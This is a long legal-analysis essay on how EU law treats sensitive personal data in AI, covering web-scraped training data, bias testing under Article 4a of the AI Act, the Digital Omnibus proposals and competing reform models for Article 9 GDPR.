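Defenders of the draft can answer that the Court has already accepted, for search engines, that whether processing is unlawful depends on what the controller can do. They can add that the Board imposes heavy duties because later removal works badly. These points make the draft a reasonable compromise, but not a safe prediction of how courts will rule. The rule on mixed datasets dates from 2023, after *GC and Others*, and the Board's section on special categories does not mention it, although Opinion 28/2024 did. Any court that reviews the final guidelines will have to explain how the two judgments fit together. The Cologne judges tried to do this, mainly by pointing to the different facts.

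Developers, by contrast, complain that they cannot do what the Board expects. National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) credits the Board with admitting that a controller may not know what it has collected and that a model cannot easily unlearn. These limits do not make the duties any lighter. Under the Court's test, a page can be sensitive because of what a reader could deduce from it, so a filter for the word "diagnosis" will miss a wedding report that names two grooms. A filter strict enough to catch such pages would also delete a great deal of harmless text. The model would then learn less about illness, religion and gay life, and would work less well for the people whom Article 9 protects.

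The conditions are also in tension. A developer must show that it is difficult or impossible to tell which pages contain sensitive data, while also running filters that identify such pages. The better the filter becomes, the weaker that claim looks. The sensible reading is that the difficulty must concern the data left after filtering, but the Board does not say this explicitly. It also does not explain what legal ground allows the filter to read health data in order to remove them.

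The Board ties the duties to the controller's capabilities and to available techniques, and it expects some sensitive data to slip through, so the charge that the draft is impossible to follow goes too far. The more serious complaint is that the draft leaves developers uncertain. It gives no error rate, testing method or example of an adequate filter, so a developer will learn whether it did enough only when an authority investigates.

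### A crawl of ten million pages

Suppose a company crawls ten million web pages to train a chatbot, and 300,000 of them contain health details about identifiable people. Its filter removes 99 per cent of these pages, so 3,000 remain. It also wrongly removes 1 per cent of the other 9.7 million pages, which is 97,000. The training set has 9,606,000 pages, and roughly one in 3,200 contains health details.

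The company cannot pick out the 3,000 pages, because it does not know which they are. If its staff read 10,000 random pages, they would find about three. These pages seem to be what the Board means by residual data, because nobody wanted them and they are there despite a measure meant to keep them out.

The figure of 3,000 does not prove this on its own, because the Board sets no threshold. An authority would ask why the pages got through the filter. If 200,000 of the 300,000 pages came from a few patients' forums, the company should have excluded those forums before the crawl. The filter would then have checked 100,000 pages and missed about 1,000, so it would be hard to call the other 2,000 unavoidable.

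If the filter ran after the download, even the 297,000 pages it caught were on the company's servers for a time. The Board accepts that this can happen but expects companies to delete the data immediately. If the company kept the pages for a later medical product, it would be processing health data on purpose and would need an exception for every page.

Before training, the company should try to reduce the 3,000 further. A second filter that caught 90 per cent of them would leave 300, though a real filter would probably catch fewer, because filters tend to miss the same pages. The company should also remove duplicates, since a model is more likely to memorise text that appears many times in its training data. It should delete any page with health details that a check finds, and if several come from the same site, it should look at the whole site.

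To test for memorisation without using real people's health data, the company can add records of a few hundred invented patients to the training set and later try to extract them from the model. It can also prompt the system with ordinary names and check that the output filter blocks any diagnosis the prompt didn't ask for.

Suppose a man writes to the company that one of the pages describes his epilepsy, and he gives the page's address. That is a plausible indication, so the company deletes the page without asking for a medical certificate. This solves the problem if he writes before training. If he writes afterwards, deletion keeps his illness out of the next model, but the current one may still contain it. The company then has to test what the chatbot reveals about him, block any answer that mentions his condition, and consider unlearning if a reliable method exists.

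The company should record which sites it excluded, the filter's error rate and how it measured that rate, what it deleted, and the test results. If the Court of Justice rejected the Board's reading, however, good records would not be enough. Under the rule on mixed datasets, one of the 3,000 pages could make it unlawful to process all 9,606,000 unless an exception applied.

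## Using sensitive data to test for discrimination

A lender has to know its applicants' ethnic origin to test whether its software rejects one ethnic group more often than others. Article 9 of the GDPR forbids the lender to record this information unless an exception applies, and until recently the exceptions rarely fit such a test. In July 2026 the EU amended its AI Act so that almost anyone who builds or uses AI may, under strict conditions, process sensitive data to find and correct bias.

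### Why the test needs the data

Deleting the ethnicity column from a dataset leaves proxies such as postcodes in place and prevents an organisation from checking whether its software treats ethnic groups differently. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) gives an example adapted from a real Dutch audit. An agency pays smaller grants to students who live with their parents, and uses a model to decide whom to investigate for fraud. The model uses only the type of education, the student's age and the distance to the parents' home. To find out whether these factors single out an ethnic group, the agency needs to know the students' actual ethnicity. Public statistics by postcode are not enough, because they describe everyone in the area, not just the students who receive grants. In the real audit, the auditors had no ethnicity data, so they tested for bias against groups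 that equality law does not protect.

The GDPR allows some tests for discrimination. EU equality directives forbid discrimination on six grounds, and two of them, age and sex, are ordinary personal data. The other four (disability, religion or belief, ethnic origin and sexual orientation) are special categories under Article 9. A lender can therefore rely on its legitimate interests to compare approval rates for men and women, but not for Catholics and Muslims.

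Equality law still applies. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral practice puts people of a certain origin at a particular disadvantage and the organisation cannot justify it objectively. Intention makes no difference (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025, *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht*). The lender could therefore be liable for an effect it could not lawfully measure.

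### How many people a test takes

Suppose the lender approves 60 per cent of majority applicants and 50 per cent of minority applicants. Statisticians usually design a test so that it raises a false alarm in only 5 per cent of cases where no gap exists, and detects a real gap of the expected size in 80 per cent of cases. These two choices supply the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the size of each group:

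(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384

A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so the lender needs about 390 people from each group. If the minority makes up 5 per cent of applicants, the lender has to learn the ethnicity of roughly 7,800 applicants to find 390 from the minority. About 4,100 would be enough if it compared the minority with every majority applicant in the sample instead of just 390.

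Detecting smaller gaps takes far more people. To detect a difference between 60 and 55 per cent, the lender needs about 1,530 people in each group, and so a sample of more than 30,000. Detecting the original ten-point gap among minority women alone would roughly double the sample needed for that gap.

### Why the GDPR's own exceptions seldom fit

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that, in most circumstances, the GDPR bars using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by AI. Explicit consent is sometimes possible, though rarely from job applicants. Some other exceptions depend on a law, but van Bekkum knew of no national law in Europe that allowed the use of such data to test for discrimination. A lender could use the exception for legal claims if a customer had already sued it, but not to check its software before being sued.

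Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that the GDPR is an obstacle to using sensitive data to test for discrimination, contrary to what some equality lawyers had suggested. They have the better argument, because the Court of Justice strictly interprets the exceptions to the ban on using such data, and preventing discrimination is not one of them.

### The AI Act's first answer

The main duties in the AI Act of 2024 concern high-risk systems, which include software for recruitment, education, credit checks and policing. The provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, must examine its training, validation and testing data for bias and take measures against it. Article 10(5) let providers process special category data for this purpose when strictly necessary. Recital 70 presented this permission as a law in the substantial public interest, as Article 9(2)(g)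 of the GDPR requires.

*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) pointed out that providers of systems that are not high-risk could not use the permission in Article 10(5), and that data brokers could not use it to collect sensitive data for others. The first limit later affected Breeze, a Dutch dating app. In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Breeze had to adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination, but a dating app is not a high-risk system, so Article 10(5) gave it no right to the necessary data. Deployers, the organisations that use a system someone else has built, could not rely on the article either.

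### Who may rely on Article 4a

The AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), deleted Article 10(5) of the AI Act and added Article 4a. Parliament passed it by 423 votes to 57 in June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and it entered into force on 27 July. The final text differs from the Commission's proposal, so older commentary may not describe the current rules.

| | Article 10(5) of 2024 | Commission proposal of November 2025 | Article 4a as adopted |
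|---|---|---|---|
| Who may process the data | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers and deployers of all AI systems and models | Providers and deployers of all AI systems and models |
| Standard | Strictly necessary | "Necessary" for high-risk providers, "necessary and proportionate" for others | Strictly necessary for everyone |
| Kinds of bias | Bias likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination | Same list for high-risk providers, unclear for others | Same list for everyone |
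| Duty to look for bias | Yes, under Article 10(2) | Unclear for others | High-risk providers only |

Van Bekkum uses the case law of the Court of Justice to explain that a measure is not strictly necessary if a less intrusive one would still achieve the aim effectively. For a bias test, the sample-size calculation is good evidence of how much data is necessary. A lender that needs 7,800 answers will find it hard to defend collecting 100,000. Collecting 500 is no easier to defend, because a sample with about 25 minority applicants cannot reliably show a ten-point gap and is therefore not necessary for the test.

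The permission already applies, but the duty to examine data for bias does not. The AI Omnibus postponed the rules for most high-risk systems to December 2027, and for those in regulated products to August 2028. The permission would have been postponed too if it had stayed in Article 10, but it is now in Article 4a. That article belongs to Chapter I of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, well before the article existed. A company that tested its system in 2025 without a valid exception may try to rely on that date in its defence, but no court has yet ruled on whether it can.

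### The conditions

A controller that relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions:

- (a) other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective;
- (b) technical limits prevent re-use of the data, and security is state of the art, including pseudonyms in place of names;
- (c) only authorised people bound to confidentiality have access, and the controller documents that access;
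- (d) no other party receives the data or gains access to them;
- (e) the controller deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- (f) its records explain why it strictly needed the sensitive data and why other data would not do.

The controller still needs a lawful basis under Article 6. For most companies this will be legitimate interests, because Article 4a does not require anyone to test.

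Condition (d) causes difficulty when one company builds a system and another uses it, as when an employer screens its applicants with a software firm's model. Both companies may now test for bias, but neither may share data on the applicants' ethnicity with the other. The employer can run the test itself and send the firm only the approval rates for each group. It is less clear whether the employer may hire an outside auditor. The GDPR does not count a processor working on the controller's instructions as a "third party", but Article 4a uses the broader phrase "other parties".

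Article 4a also leaves a gap for providers of high-risk AI systems, which have the heaviest duties. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) criticised the old Article 10(5) because it covered only the data used in development, while the AI Act also requires these providers to monitor their systems after launch. Article 4a drops that limit for deployers and for providers of other systems, but for providers of high-risk systems it still refers to the rules on training, validation and testing data. On a literal reading, the maker of a dating app may therefore use sensitive data to check its live results more freely than the maker of recruitment software. The recruitment software maker could argue that live results become testing data for its next version.

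### The dispute over the extension

The Commission wanted to make it easier for AI companies to comply with data protection law. In recital 9 of the AI Omnibus, the legislature reasons that bias can also come from the way a deployer uses a system, or from systems outside the high-risk list. It gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits and licences, which can keep certain groups from using public services.

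Industry welcomed the change. Tim Hickman of the law firm White & Case says in *EU Digital Omnibus Package* (Hitchcock, 2026) that no other ground in Article 9 is viable for testing AI systems. This is slightly overstated, since a company can ask volunteers for explicit consent, but it describes an employer's position well.

In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, adopted in January 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported the extension in principle but asked for limits. They accepted that undetected bias may harm more people than the test does, and that no list of high-risk systems can be complete. But they feared that a company could use bias testing as an excuse to collect data it wanted anyway.

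The authorities got much of what they asked for. The legislature restored "strictly necessary", applied the list of relevant biases to everyone and added the example of permits. The authorities had also complained that the word "may" left it unclear whether all providers and deployers would have to test, and the final text states that they do not. The article does not include the limit they requested, to cases where the risk of harm is "sufficiently serious". A deployer of an ordinary system can therefore use the permission for any bias likely to have a negative impact on fundamental rights, however small, if it can show strict necessity.

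*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that letting AI providers interpret these words encourages inconsistent and self-serving readings at the expense of data protection. Authorities can review the records later, but the provider will already have the data.

Permission to collect data does not settle what counts as bias either. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) notes that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act specifies how to measure it. Suppose the lender approves 80 per cent of applicants who could repay and 20 per cent of those who could not, whatever their ethnicity. If two thirds of majority applicants and half of minority applicants could repay, the approval rates are 60 and 50 per cent. This ten-point gap disappears if only applicants who could repay are compared. Whether the gap is unlawful depends on whether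 the lender can justify its criteria, and partly on whether its records of who could repay are fair. Courts may also find discrimination in a system that passes a fairness metric, as He and colleagues point out.

These objections show that Article 4a is not enough to prevent discrimination. They are weaker arguments against having the article, because without the data the lender would not know there was a gap to explain.

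### Ways to avoid holding the data

Condition (a) requires a controller to consider alternatives before using sensitive data. *Fairness versus Privacy*, a paper from Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, reports that accurate sensitive data are hard to obtain and that methods for protecting privacy in bias analysis have been little studied.

The simplest alternative is a panel of volunteers who give explicit consent, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose the lender approved 500 of 1,000 minority applicants. If 30 per cent of the approved applicants answer but only 20 per cent of the rejected ones, the panel contains 150 approved and 100 rejected people, an approval rate of 60 per cent. If the lender approved 60 per cent of majority applicants, and they answer equally often whatever their result, the panel would show no gap between the groups. Article 4a does not solve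 this problem, because it lifts the ban on processing but does not oblige anyone to answer.

A lender could instead guess ethnicity from names and postcodes. The guesses are also special category data, so Article 9 still applies, and they are less accurate. If only 70 per cent of the people the lender labels as minority applicants belong to a minority, the group's measured approval rate is about 53 per cent, the gap shrinks to seven points, and the test needs twice as many people. Guessing from postcodes is particularly unhelpful when the software also uses them, because the test would miss minority applicants who live outside the postcodes associated with their group, and the software may treat those applicants differently. Van Bekkum adds that developers probably need real sensitive data to check the guesses.

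Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate real ones. A tester can use them to check whether software reacts to a name, for example by submitting the same invented application under two names. They cannot show how ethnicity is linked to income or address among the lender's real applicants, unless whoever generates them already has real data on that link. He and colleagues used synthetic records for a narrower purpose, to check that their own software calculated correctly.

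Their main proposal is a trusted third party, such as a research centre. After an applicant learns the result, the recruitment site redirects her to the third party's page, where she may state her ethnicity. Suppose her group has the code 3. The third party picks a random number, say 58, sends the employer 61, keeps −58 and deletes the original answer. Neither number alone reveals her answer, but they add up to 3. The two organisations then use secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method, to calculate results for each group without either seeing an individual's answer. Applicants who decline get a dummy code, so the employer cannot tell who answered.

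The researchers ran the system on 1,778,532 applications to a large European job platform in about 46 minutes, so speed is not an obstacle. They acknowledge that it is still unclear how many rejected applicants would answer. The protection also fails if the two organisations secretly combine their numbers. The arrangement relies on the applicant's explicit consent. A company that wanted to rely on Article 4a would have to explain how using a third party to collect the answers is compatible with condition (d).

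### A lender's test

Suppose the lender built its own credit software, which makes it the provider of a high-risk system. It can first test for discrimination by sex and age, using data it already holds. For ethnicity it needs 7,800 answers, so if one applicant in four replies, it has to ask roughly 31,200 people. It should ask after the loan decision, explain the purpose and state that refusing has no effect.

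The lender stores the answers under pseudonyms, apart from the loan files, and gives access to two named analysts. Its records contain the sample calculation and the reasons why synthetic data and guesses would not work. If the analysts find a gap that the lender cannot justify, it changes the model, repeats the test on the same answers and then deletes the answers. It may keep the approval rates for each group, which identify nobody in groups of this size. When it replaces the model two years later, it will have to collect answers from new applicants.

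## Proposals to narrow, keep or replace the list

The AI Omnibus allowed bias testing with sensitive data but did not change Article 9 of the GDPR. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, on the same day as the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR. An early draft of the Digital Omnibus would have limited most of Article 9 to data that directly reveal a sensitive fact.

### The draft that leaked

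The draft became public in early November 2025, before the Commission had approved it. noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna founded by Maximilian Schrems, sets the old and new provisions side by side in its *Text of the internal draft amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy*.

For most categories, Article 9(1) would have covered only data that "directly reveals in relation to a specific data subject" a listed fact. A new Article 4(15) would have limited health data to data that "directly reveal information specifically about" someone's health status. Genetic data and biometric data used for identification would have kept their present protection.

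In a recital, the drafters reasoned that extra protection is proportionate only where processing could create significant risks. They saw no such risk if someone could learn the sensitive fact "only by means of an intellectual operation involving comparison, cross-referencing, collation or deduction", or if the information did not concern a particular person "with certainty". In those cases, they thought the general rules in Articles 5 and 6 would be enough. They took much of this language from the Court of Justice's rulings on spouses' names and medicine orders, but reached the opposite conclusion.

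When a customer orders hay fever tablets on Amazon, the order shows a name, an address and a product. A reader can learn about her health only by deducing it from what the product treats, so the order would have been ordinary data. It would also have failed the certainty condition, because she may have bought the tablets for someone else. The German pharmacist could then have relied on the contract with each customer, and the competitor's complaint about missing consent would have had no basis.

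The spouse's name in a Lithuanian declaration of interests would also have become ordinary data, since a reader learns the official's sexual orientation only by comparing the two names. But publishing the name online would still have been unlawful, because the Court had found in the same judgment, under the ordinary rules of Article 6, that publication went further than the fight against corruption required.

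The draft would have helped companies that build systems to infer information about people. Austrian Post estimated its party scores from group averages, so it could have argued that a score revealed nothing directly or with certainty about the man it was assigned to. A retailer whose illness flag is right one time in four could have argued this even more easily. noyb gives the example of a woman who lost a pregnancy and then kept receiving advertisements for children's products, matched to the age the child would have reached. Advertising systems had deduced the pregnancy, which she had never put online, and under the draft she would typically have lost her rights under Article 9.

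noyb objected that the change would breach the Council of Europe's Convention 108, where the word "revealing" comes from. This is not its best argument, because the convention does not define the word and requires only appropriate safeguards, which a defender of the draft could find in the GDPR's general rules. A better one concerns people who keep things to themselves. A patient who tells an online service that she has cancer would have had Article 9's protection for that statement. Another who said nothing would have had none when the service worked out her illness from her searches.

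### The two exceptions the Commission proposed

The Commission dropped these changes before it published the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. The final version left the definition of special category data unchanged (Brandstätter, 2025, *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*). The Commission instead proposed adding two exceptions to Article 9(2).

The exception for artificial intelligence, point (k), would cover sensitive data that remain in an AI system, a model or its datasets although the developer does not need them. It comes with conditions in a new Article 9(5):

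- the developer must take technical and organisational measures to avoid collecting such data;
- if it nevertheless finds some in its datasets or in the model, it must remove them;
- if removal would take disproportionate effort, for instance because it would have to rebuild the model, it must promptly keep the data out of the system's outputs and away from third parties.

A company that needs health data for its purpose, such as one building a chatbot for diabetics, could not use point (k) and would need another exception.

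The Commission's proposal would remove the biggest legal risk for the company that crawled ten million pages and could not find the last 3,000 with health details. Those pages would fall under an exception, so they could no longer make the use of the other 9.6 million unlawful. The European Data Protection Board reached a similar result in its July 2026 draft guidelines on web scraping, but only by extending a ruling on search engines. The Commission's version would rest on legislation and would be more lenient in one respect, because a developer that found information about a man's epilepsy in a trained model could leave it there if removing it took too much effort, as long as no user saw it.

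Point (l) would permit biometric verification, meaning a check that someone is who she claims to be, if the check is necessary and either the biometric data or the means of using them are under her sole control. An office door could qualify if the employee's facial template is stored only on her badge, or if the employer stores it in encrypted form and she alone holds the key. A door that compares her face with a readable template on the company's server would not qualify. The proposal treats verification as banned by Article 9 unless an exception applies, which would settle the present doubt about whether the article covers such checks.

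noyb's main complaints concern point (k). The AI Act defines an AI system so broadly that much ordinary software would benefit, and the exception covers the operation of a system as well as its training. A company might then be allowed to do with AI what it could not do with a conventional database. noyb also finds it "unheard of" to justify a limit on a fundamental right by the burden on those who interfere with it. That goes too far, since the Court of Justice itself took account of what a search engine is able to do when it decided what Article 9 requires of one. The complaint about operation is harder to answer. Data left over from a crawl are a problem of training, and the Commission's reasons explain much less well why a company that runs a finished system needs the same relief.

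*EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a post on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, recommends adopting the exception for sensitive data that turn up incidentally in AI training.

### The authorities and the member states respond

In Joint Opinion 2/2026, adopted on 10 February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supported the exception for biometric verification under the person's sole control. They asked for a clearer scope for the AI exception and for safeguards throughout an AI system's life.

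The two authorities were much more critical of the Commission's proposal that information should not be personal data for a company that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* reports that they opposed it. The Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", as quoted in White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

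This amendment also matters for the list, because information that is not personal data cannot be special category data. Grindr's advertising partners received an identifier, a location and the fact that the phone's owner used the app, but no name. Under the amendment, each partner could have argued that it could not identify anyone and that the GDPR therefore did not apply to it. The Commission had withdrawn its proposal to narrow Article 9 directly but kept this amendment, which would have taken some of the same data outside the GDPR altogether.

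The member states removed this amendment early in their negotiations in the Council. EDRi, a network of European digital rights organisations, welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) of the Council's compromise, but still thought that rejecting the whole proposal was the safest course (*The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

The member states' ambassadors failed to adopt a compromise on 7 October but agreed on a 179-page text on 21 October, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). That text is the Council's mandate, its starting point for negotiations with Parliament.

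The Council kept both exceptions. White reports that it added safeguards for sensitive data in biometric verification and in AI training. For AI, *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a rule limited to incidental and residual data in the training material. A company may not collect such data on purpose and must delete any it finds. If deletion is technically impossible, it must keep the data out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. The limit to incidental and residual data matches the wording of the EDPB's scraping guidelines, so the two approaches are now more alike.

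The Council's text keeps the current definition of personal data, but Cornelißen points out that a new Article 25a brings back part of the Commission's idea. Pseudonymised data, meaning data that no longer identify someone without additional information, would not be personal data for a third party that cannot identify the person. They would become personal data again if that party passed them to someone who can. Grindr's partners might try to rely on this article, although an identifier that singles out one phone may be enough to make its owner identifiable.

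noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement on the Council's text, criticises a different clause, Article 88bis, which would let companies rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. noyb argues that this would make almost any use of personal data for AI lawful. Cornelißen expects that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, because the legal basis the clause refers to requires it. His reading fits the structure of the GDPR better. On either reading, the clause concerns Article 6, so a company using sensitive data would still need an Article 9 exception.

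### Parliament's timetable

Formal talks cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June 2026. The draft largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members of Parliament then tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Rijo reports that noyb, itself an interested party, classed 248 of the amendments from the centre-right European People's Party as weakening privacy. The political camps were still far apart in early October, Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*.

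Parliament's position is expected in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Parliament and the Council then have to agree on one text in talks with the Commission, known as trilogues. Lithuania would lead for the member states, because Ireland's six-month presidency of the Council will have ended.

None of the three institutions' texts so far would shorten or replace the list itself. Lawyers have argued for decades about whether someone should.

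### Limiting Article 9 to stated facts

Supporters of the leaked draft can cite evidence that almost any data can yield a sensitive inference. In *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (2026), the American privacy scholar Daniel Solove cites an overview of 327 studies in which researchers inferred attributes such as health, religion, politics and sexual orientation from other data. He also retells the case of Target, an American retailer that identified pregnant customers from purchases such as unscented lotion, cotton balls and vitamins.

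If buying cotton balls can reveal a pregnancy, a shop cannot tell which of its records are sensitive. It can either ignore the rule or ask every customer for explicit consent. If the rule covered only stated facts, the shop could identify the sensitive records by reading its own database. People would still have some protection, because the shop would need a lawful basis, a fair purpose and adequate security. The maximum fine for processing without a lawful basis is also the same as for breaching Article 9.

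The evidence is a little weaker than it sounds. Solove writes that researchers correctly identified people's race from Facebook Likes 95 per cent of the time, but that figure comes from comparing people in pairs, which is much easier than labelling a whole population. The doping judgment and the Austrian Post rulings also show that, even on the wide reading, not every conceivable inference counts as special category data.

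A rule about stated facts also has an unclear border. A German payslip with a deduction for church tax does not state the employee's religion, and a prescription for insulin does not state that the patient has diabetes, but every reader infers both. A reader has to look up the advertising code IAB7-3 to learn that it stands for HIV and AIDS, which is a kind of cross-referencing. On a literal reading of the leaked recital, a company could have kept data about HIV out of Article 9 by using a code instead of the word.

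### Keeping the wide reading

The Court of Justice, noyb and EDRi all defend broad protection, because inferring sensitive information about someone can harm them as much as stating it explicitly. noyb gives the example of employers who use toilet-break statistics to work out that a worker is ill. If the law protected only explicit statements, anyone who wanted this information could use a model to act on the correlation without writing it down.

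noyb adds that it has hardly ever seen a case in which data revealed a sensitive fact directly. People complain about what others can find out, so Article 9 would, in its experience, largely lose its application. This is good evidence about online tracking and less good evidence about Article 9 as a whole. Hospitals, insurers and employers hold enormous numbers of explicit diagnoses, and the article's strict conditions shape what they do every day without anyone complaining to noyb.

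The usual reply is that a rule covering nearly all personal data protects very little. A plumber who keeps a list of clients' surnames will ignore it, and customers will click through the consent requests of companies that comply. The authorities cannot pursue everyone who keeps a customer list, and even a case as clear as Grindr's took almost six years.

Defenders of the wide reading can answer that Grindr and Austrian Post both lost. Each company's main defence was that its data did not state anyone's orientation or opinion. A narrower Article 9 would have let that defence succeed, and the proceedings would have been shorter only because the complainants would have lost on that point.

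### Rules on use, harm or context

Spiros Simitis, who reviewed national laws on sensitive data for the Council of Europe in 1999, doubted that data are sensitive in themselves. He thought that any personal data can become sensitive, depending on the purpose and circumstances of their use, and that a list is useful mainly as a warning that the general rules may not be enough. Solove went further in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), arguing that the law should drop the special treatment of sensitive data and regulate according to the harm and risk of each use.

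A rule based on harm could protect people whom the list misses. Debts and home addresses are ordinary data, yet disclosure can ruin a person in debt or lead to the death of a woman hiding from a violent former husband. The stricter rules would also not apply to a plumber who keeps customers' details to send them bills, since this harms nobody.

Solove also argues in his October article that people's agreement to hand over their data means little if they cannot know what a company will infer from it. Target's customers thought they were telling the company that they had bought soap. Consent is only one of the GDPR's six lawful bases, so Solove exaggerates when he writes that the GDPR requires it. But for sensitive data, explicit consent is often the only realistic exception for a private company, so his criticism is stronger there than under Article 6.

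If a general test of harm replaced the list, the company that profits from a use of data would be the first to decide whether that use is harmful. The GDPR leaves much of that judgement to companies for ordinary data, but not for the listed categories, where lawmakers trusted companies least.

Data also outlast the purpose they were collected for. Before the Second World War, Dutch population registers recorded religion for routine administrative reasons. An assessment of the registers in 1935 would probably have found no harm, but a few years later the German occupiers used them to find Jews. A ban on recording religion without a strong reason would have helped without requiring anyone to predict the occupation.

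Some reformers would keep a list but make the rules around it depend more on risk. The European Law Institute's *ELI Response Proposed Revisions to the Digital Omnibus* calls for more risk-based data protection. It also suggests moving a simplified version of the AI Act's permission for bias testing into Article 9, where controllers would find it beside the other exceptions.

### Purpose first, with context as a backstop

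Paul Quinn and Gianclaudio Malgieri look for a position between a fixed list and a purely contextual test. They worry that if context alone decides, improving analysis will eventually make nearly all data sensitive. They therefore prefer a definition that depends mainly on the controller's purpose, with context as a backstop. Under that definition, a company that processes shopping data to find ill customers would be processing health data. Context would also bring in some cases where the company has no such aim but the circumstances make a sensitive conclusion likely.

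This approach resembles the British regulator's test of intention but avoids that test's worst gap. The backstop could cover a database that obviously reveals customers' illnesses, whatever its owner intends.

The weakness of the backstop is that courts would still have to decide how likely the conclusion must be and whose knowledge counts, which the Court of Justice has left open under the present law. But they would face these questions less often, since purpose would settle many cases, including the plumber's.

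### Regulating the inference itself

*A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), by Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford, proposes shifting attention to inferences. It argues that data protection law concentrates on the data used in an analysis and gives people too little control over the conclusions drawn from it. The paper would give people a right to reasonable inferences where the stakes are high, meaning inferences that invade privacy or damage reputations, or that are hard to verify but used for important decisions.

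Before drawing such an inference, the controller would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. Afterwards, people could challenge an inference they thought unreasonable.

Austrian Post would have struggled to explain, as the right would require, why age, education and address are an acceptable basis for estimating a named person's politics. It would also have struggled to defend the reliability of scores that it had copied from whole groups to their members. The right would not depend on a list, so it would apply equally to a model that predicts who will default on a debt or leave a job.

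A reliability test works badly for some of the facts that Article 9 protects, because a correct inference can hurt more than a mistaken one. If software exposes a man as gay in a hostile workplace, its accuracy does not protect him. Only the other two conditions help him, and they depend on what counts as acceptable, which a company and its customers may well disagree about.

A right to reasonable inferences also does little when whoever holds the data draws no inference. The Lithuanian ethics commission only published a form, and any conclusions about the official's sexual orientation would have come from strangers reading it. The commission had made no inference that it could justify or the official could challenge. The right therefore makes more sense as an addition to Article 9 than as a substitute.

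### Four records under each rule

The same records fare very differently under the five approaches.

| Approach | Order for hay fever tablets | Spouse's name on a public website | Illness flag that is right one time in four | Plumber's list of surnames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated facts only (leaked draft) | Ordinary data | Ordinary data | Probably ordinary data | Ordinary data |
| Wide reading (present law) | Special category | Special category | Probably special category | Unsettled |
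| Purpose, with context as a backstop | Ordinary, unless the seller studies customers' health | Probably special category, because any reader can make the deduction | Special category, because the retailer is looking for illness | Ordinary data |
| Use and harm | Strict rules for harmful uses, such as sale to an insurer | Strict rules where exposure could put someone at risk | Depends on what the retailer does with the flag | No strict rules |
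| Reasonable inferences | No extra duty until someone draws an inference | No extra duty for the publisher | Retailer must justify the flag beforehand | No extra duty |

The wide reading is the only approach that clearly protects the medicine order before anyone uses it. The same test also makes it the only approach that leaves the plumber in doubt.

### What the disagreement turns on

Critics of the present law think that no line between sensitive and ordinary data can hold for long. Solove warns that lawmakers who do not know what AI will be able to infer are "flying blind". A shopping history that revealed nothing in 2015 may reveal an illness to a better model in 2027, even if no entry has changed. However, data protection law already draws one line that moves with technology. Under recital 26 of the GDPR, whether information identifies someone depends on the technology available at the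 time, and companies have to review that judgement as techniques improve. They could also review what their data might reveal, but doing so for every dataset is more work, and a small business is unlikely to do it.

It is harder to tell whether a wide Article 9 weakens enforcement. The Commission's drafters and noyb both argue from examples, which support different conclusions. If only the authorities enforced the rules, a wide scope might do little damage, since they could pursue companies like Grindr and leave plumbers alone. But competitors may also be able to sue, as the German pharmacist found, and they have no reason to focus on the worst offenders. Limiting who may sue over an indirect disclosure would ease the burden on small firms without removing anyone's protection, but neither the leaked draft nor the Commission's proposal does this.

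Supporters of a list and supporters of a harm test also disagree about when anyone can judge the danger. For a list to work, a legislature must be able to say in advance that files on religion or health are dangerous, whoever holds them, whereas a harm test requires each company to foresee the consequences of its own particular use. The two exceptions in the Digital Omnibus combine these ideas by keeping the list and having the legislature decide in advance that certain uses, such as a face check that the person controls herself, are safe enough to allow. This avoids leaving the decision to the company, but it is slow. If Parliament keeps to its timetable, it will have taken fifteen months to reach a first position on two exceptions.
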